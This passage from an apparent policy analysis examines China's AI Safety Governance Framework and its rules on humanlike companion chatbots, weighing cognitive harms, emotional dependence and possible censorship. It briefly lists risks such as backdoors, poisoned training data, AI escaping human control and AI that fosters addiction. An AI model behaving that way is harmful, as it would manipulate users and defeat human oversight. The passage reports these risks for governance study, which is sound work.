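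Harm A may be better addressed by a law that isn't specific to AI. Hospitals already record what doctors find, so a health regulator could require hospitals to switch the software off for a sample of examinations and compare the results. It could then set a minimum standard for doctors' unaided work without proving what caused any decline. Schools do something similar when they give supervised exams.

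Harm C is much harder to legislate for, because nobody knows which conduct to prohibit or whom to hold responsible. But a government could measure it by regularly testing how well a random sample of adults can weigh an argument without AI, much as governments already survey literacy. Falling scores wouldn't show that AI was the cause, but they would give legislators a reason to investigate.

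## China's AI safety framework

Unlike the EU and California, China has an official classification of AI risks with a category for cognition. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists "cognitive risks" alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The category covers what information people receive and who influences public opinion, but not whether people can still think without AI. The next version warned about emotional dependence and lost independence in learning, apparently under a different heading. Binding rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026.

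TC260 is a committee that writes technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. Research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version of the framework, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework isn't binding.

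### The cognitive category of 2024

The first version separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application:

| Class | Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Bias; invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Illegal collection; poisoned training data |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors; foreign export restrictions |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | False content; cyberattacks |
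| Application | Real world | 3 | Faulty medical AI; help with weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | Information cocoons; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination; AI that escapes human control |

An information cocoon forms when a service learns what someone likes and shows them little else. TC260's cognitive warfare category includes fake news, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' affairs and social media bots that gain "agenda-setting power".

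Neither of these is the same as weakened reasoning. Someone who reads only one newspaper may still reason well about what it reports, and reading ten doesn't prevent a person from losing the habit of weighing one account against another. Researchers would look for an information cocoon by recording what people see, but they would test for weaker reasoning by asking people to assess an argument without AI.

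The countermeasures follow the same idea of cognition. TC260 calls for technology that identifies untruthful outputs so that the law can regulate them, limits on systems that profile users' preferences and "personal mindset", and better tools for detecting AI-generated content. The limits on profiling might weaken information cocoons and would also protect privacy, but none of the three measures would give anyone practice in thinking.

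Harm C, a decline in how well a population reasons and deliberates, therefore fits the category only when bad information causes the decline. The imaginary town falls outside the category because its assistant is accurate and even-handed.

The advice at the end of the document comes closer to the other two test harms. The document advises companies to assess how their products affect users' mental health, and ordinary users to guard against addiction and excessive use among minors. This touches on harm B, in which a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or has a delusion that the chatbot confirms, but it leaves much of the prevention to families.

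Under the framework, organisations in key fields, including health, should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and should record when people reject the AI's advice. In an accident, they should be able to "swiftly shift to human-based or traditional methods". A hospital can't do that if its doctors can no longer find tumours unaided, so following this advice would mean checking for harm A, a doctor's loss of unaided skill. The records could also help, because a doctor who never rejects the AI's advice may have stopped questioning it.

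The framework's 26 risks don't include the loss of skill among people who rely on AI. It ends with a table that matches each risk to its countermeasures, and nothing in that table would lead an official to test how well a doctor performs without the software.

### What version 2.0 added

TC260 released a second version on 15 September 2025. It adds a third class, "derivative" risks from the large-scale use of AI across society, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. These risks include job losses, pressure on energy supplies, and threats to education and innovation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to the first version, but the text of that version has only two.

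Some risks in the new derivative class were already in the first version, which put upheaval in the social order and AI that escapes human control under ethical risks. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, reports both under the derivative class. Under the same class, Jiang quotes a warning that humanlike products can lead users to "form emotional dependence", which then shapes their behaviour and creates "social and ethical risks".

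On education, Sheehan and Singer report a concern that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". This concern is much closer to weakened reasoning than anything in the 2024 cognitive category. It also looks justified in hindsight, because the large exam losses among students in one Chinese county came to light the following year.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and one of the framework's expert commentators, seems to have understood "cognitive" in the older sense, in which cognition is something that rivals fight over. Wang said that the new section went beyond familiar topics such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation". Chalkidis and Søgaard use "cognitive" for what happens to a person's own abilities, so a search for the word in both documents would find two different subjects.

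The framework's second version covers harm B better than the first, at least for dependence. The passage Jiang quotes doesn't mention delusions, and it presents dependence mainly as a problem for society and less as one for the lonely person who can't log off.

Harm A fits only loosely. A student who never learns to write an essay has lost some "independent learning", but an experienced doctor who gets worse at spotting polyps hasn't obviously lost the ability to learn, do research or create. Harm C fits in part, since a country whose people stop learning independently will probably reason less well. Learning, research and creativity are also abilities an economy needs. The list doesn't include judging political arguments, though a short translated phrase is weak evidence of what the framework excludes.

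The second version also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Counting scale should raise the grades of slow harms, because a small effect on a hundred million people matters. Counting intelligence could lower them, since fairly simple systems may cause harms A and B. The grades of these harms therefore depend largely on how regulators combine the three factors.

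### The 2026 revision

TC260 released a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026 and updated the classification of risks, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says that the new version keeps the three classes and adds a separate framework for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users.

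The new concerns are mostly about what AI systems do. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of automated cyberattacks, digital failures that spread into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. It doesn't mention dependence or learning. In the English text, the classification of derivative risks takes up about three pages, while the appendix on agents takes up about fourteen. Page counts are a crude measure, and a new subject needs more explanation, but Chinese officials seem to have been drawn to the same frontier risks as the companies and the International AI Safety Report.

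### Rules for humanlike chatbots

A binding regulation now covers dependence. The CAC published draft rules on humanlike AI services and took comments from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports. The draft covered services that simulate human personalities and emotions. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) lists AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as examples.

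The draft's rules on dependence went further than California's companion-chatbot law. Companies could not design chatbots with the goal of replacing users' social contact or making them addicted. They would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene if someone showed extreme distress or signs of addiction. If a user spoke of a plan to commit suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

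The draft also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. A teenager who logs off before California's three-hour reminder appears could still see this one, though it might not persuade them to stop.

Five agencies published the final rules on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules took effect on 15 July. They differ from the draft, so the draft is not a safe guide to what companies must do now. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* reports that the final scope is much narrower than the draft's, covering only services that provide sustained emotional interaction and excluding customer service bots and productivity tools. Article 10 of the final text sets design requirements, according to Digital Policy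 Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*.

The narrower scope makes sense for a rule about emotional attachment, but, like California's law, it leaves out harm A and most of harm C. Because the rule covers only companions, it doesn't address the concern about learning raised in version 2.0.

### A neglected harm, or a reason to censor?

China arguably recognised a harm that others missed. Version 2.0 of the framework named emotional dependence a month before OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and five months before the International AI Safety Report gave human autonomy its own section. Binding rules on humanlike services were in force ten months after Version 2.0. The CAC guided the framework and helped issue the rules, but the order of events doesn't prove that the framework led to the rules.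 Officials also seem to take emotional dependence seriously as a problem in itself. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes users' emotional dependence and information security as increasingly prominent risks.

A more suspicious reader would say that a government could easily use a broad cognitive category to control information. The first version warns that AI can "shape public values and cognitive thinking", and elsewhere it lists a threat to "ideological security". Suppose a chatbot accurately describes a protest that the authorities want people to forget. An official could call the answer a cognitive risk because it shapes public values, and require the company to remove it. Officials could then justify keeping facts from people as a way of protecting their minds, which would make harm C worse because people can't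 weigh evidence they haven't seen.

Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They expected content control to remain the priority after version 2.0 of the framework. The draft rules on humanlike services also barred content that endangers national security. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists national security and public interests before citizens' rights among the aims of the final rules. That wording by itself is weak evidence of regulators' priorities, since Chinese regulations often use similar formulas.

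But China doesn't need a cognitive category to censor chatbots. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the country's earlier AI regulations already focused on content safety, along with algorithms and data protection. A non-binding list adds little to those powers, but it may provide a more respectable reason for using them, both in China and in countries that borrow from the framework.

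Concern about influence campaigns extends beyond China. The EU's Code of Practice covers "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs, and OpenAI has adopted similar language. How dangerous such a category is depends on who decides what counts as distortion and whether critics can safely challenge that decision.

The duties on dependence carry a different risk, which is that rules meant to look after users could produce records useful for surveillance. To intervene when someone becomes dependent, a company has to examine private conversations and know whose they are. A study of anonymised conversations like Anthropic's can estimate how common a problem is, but it doesn't identify the person who needs help. The Ministry of Public Security is one of the five agencies behind the final rules.

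On balance, the suspicious reading fits the 2024 cognitive category better, while the sympathetic reading fits the later passages on dependence and learning. Anyone who wants to copy the useful part could define cognitive harm in terms of people's abilities rather than their beliefs. Tests of unaided skill don't require an official to decide which political opinions are healthy. This approach works less well for a society's ability to tell true from false, because somebody has to supply the right answers, but examiners could at least choose non-political questions.

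### Enforcement

The framework itself is not enforceable, but China tends to turn such documents into binding standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after the framework's first version, and that some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Labels help people recognise fakes, so the first part of the framework to become enforceable was again about information. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

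The rules on humanlike services are now enforceable. Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they limit how models behave and hold providers liable for violations. Enforcement will be better evidence of regulators' priorities than the wording of the rules. If regulators mostly punish companies for forbidden political content, the suspicious reading will look right, even if every company displays its reminders. If they order a popular companion app to change a design that keeps lonely users talking, they will have addressed harm B in a way few governments have tried.
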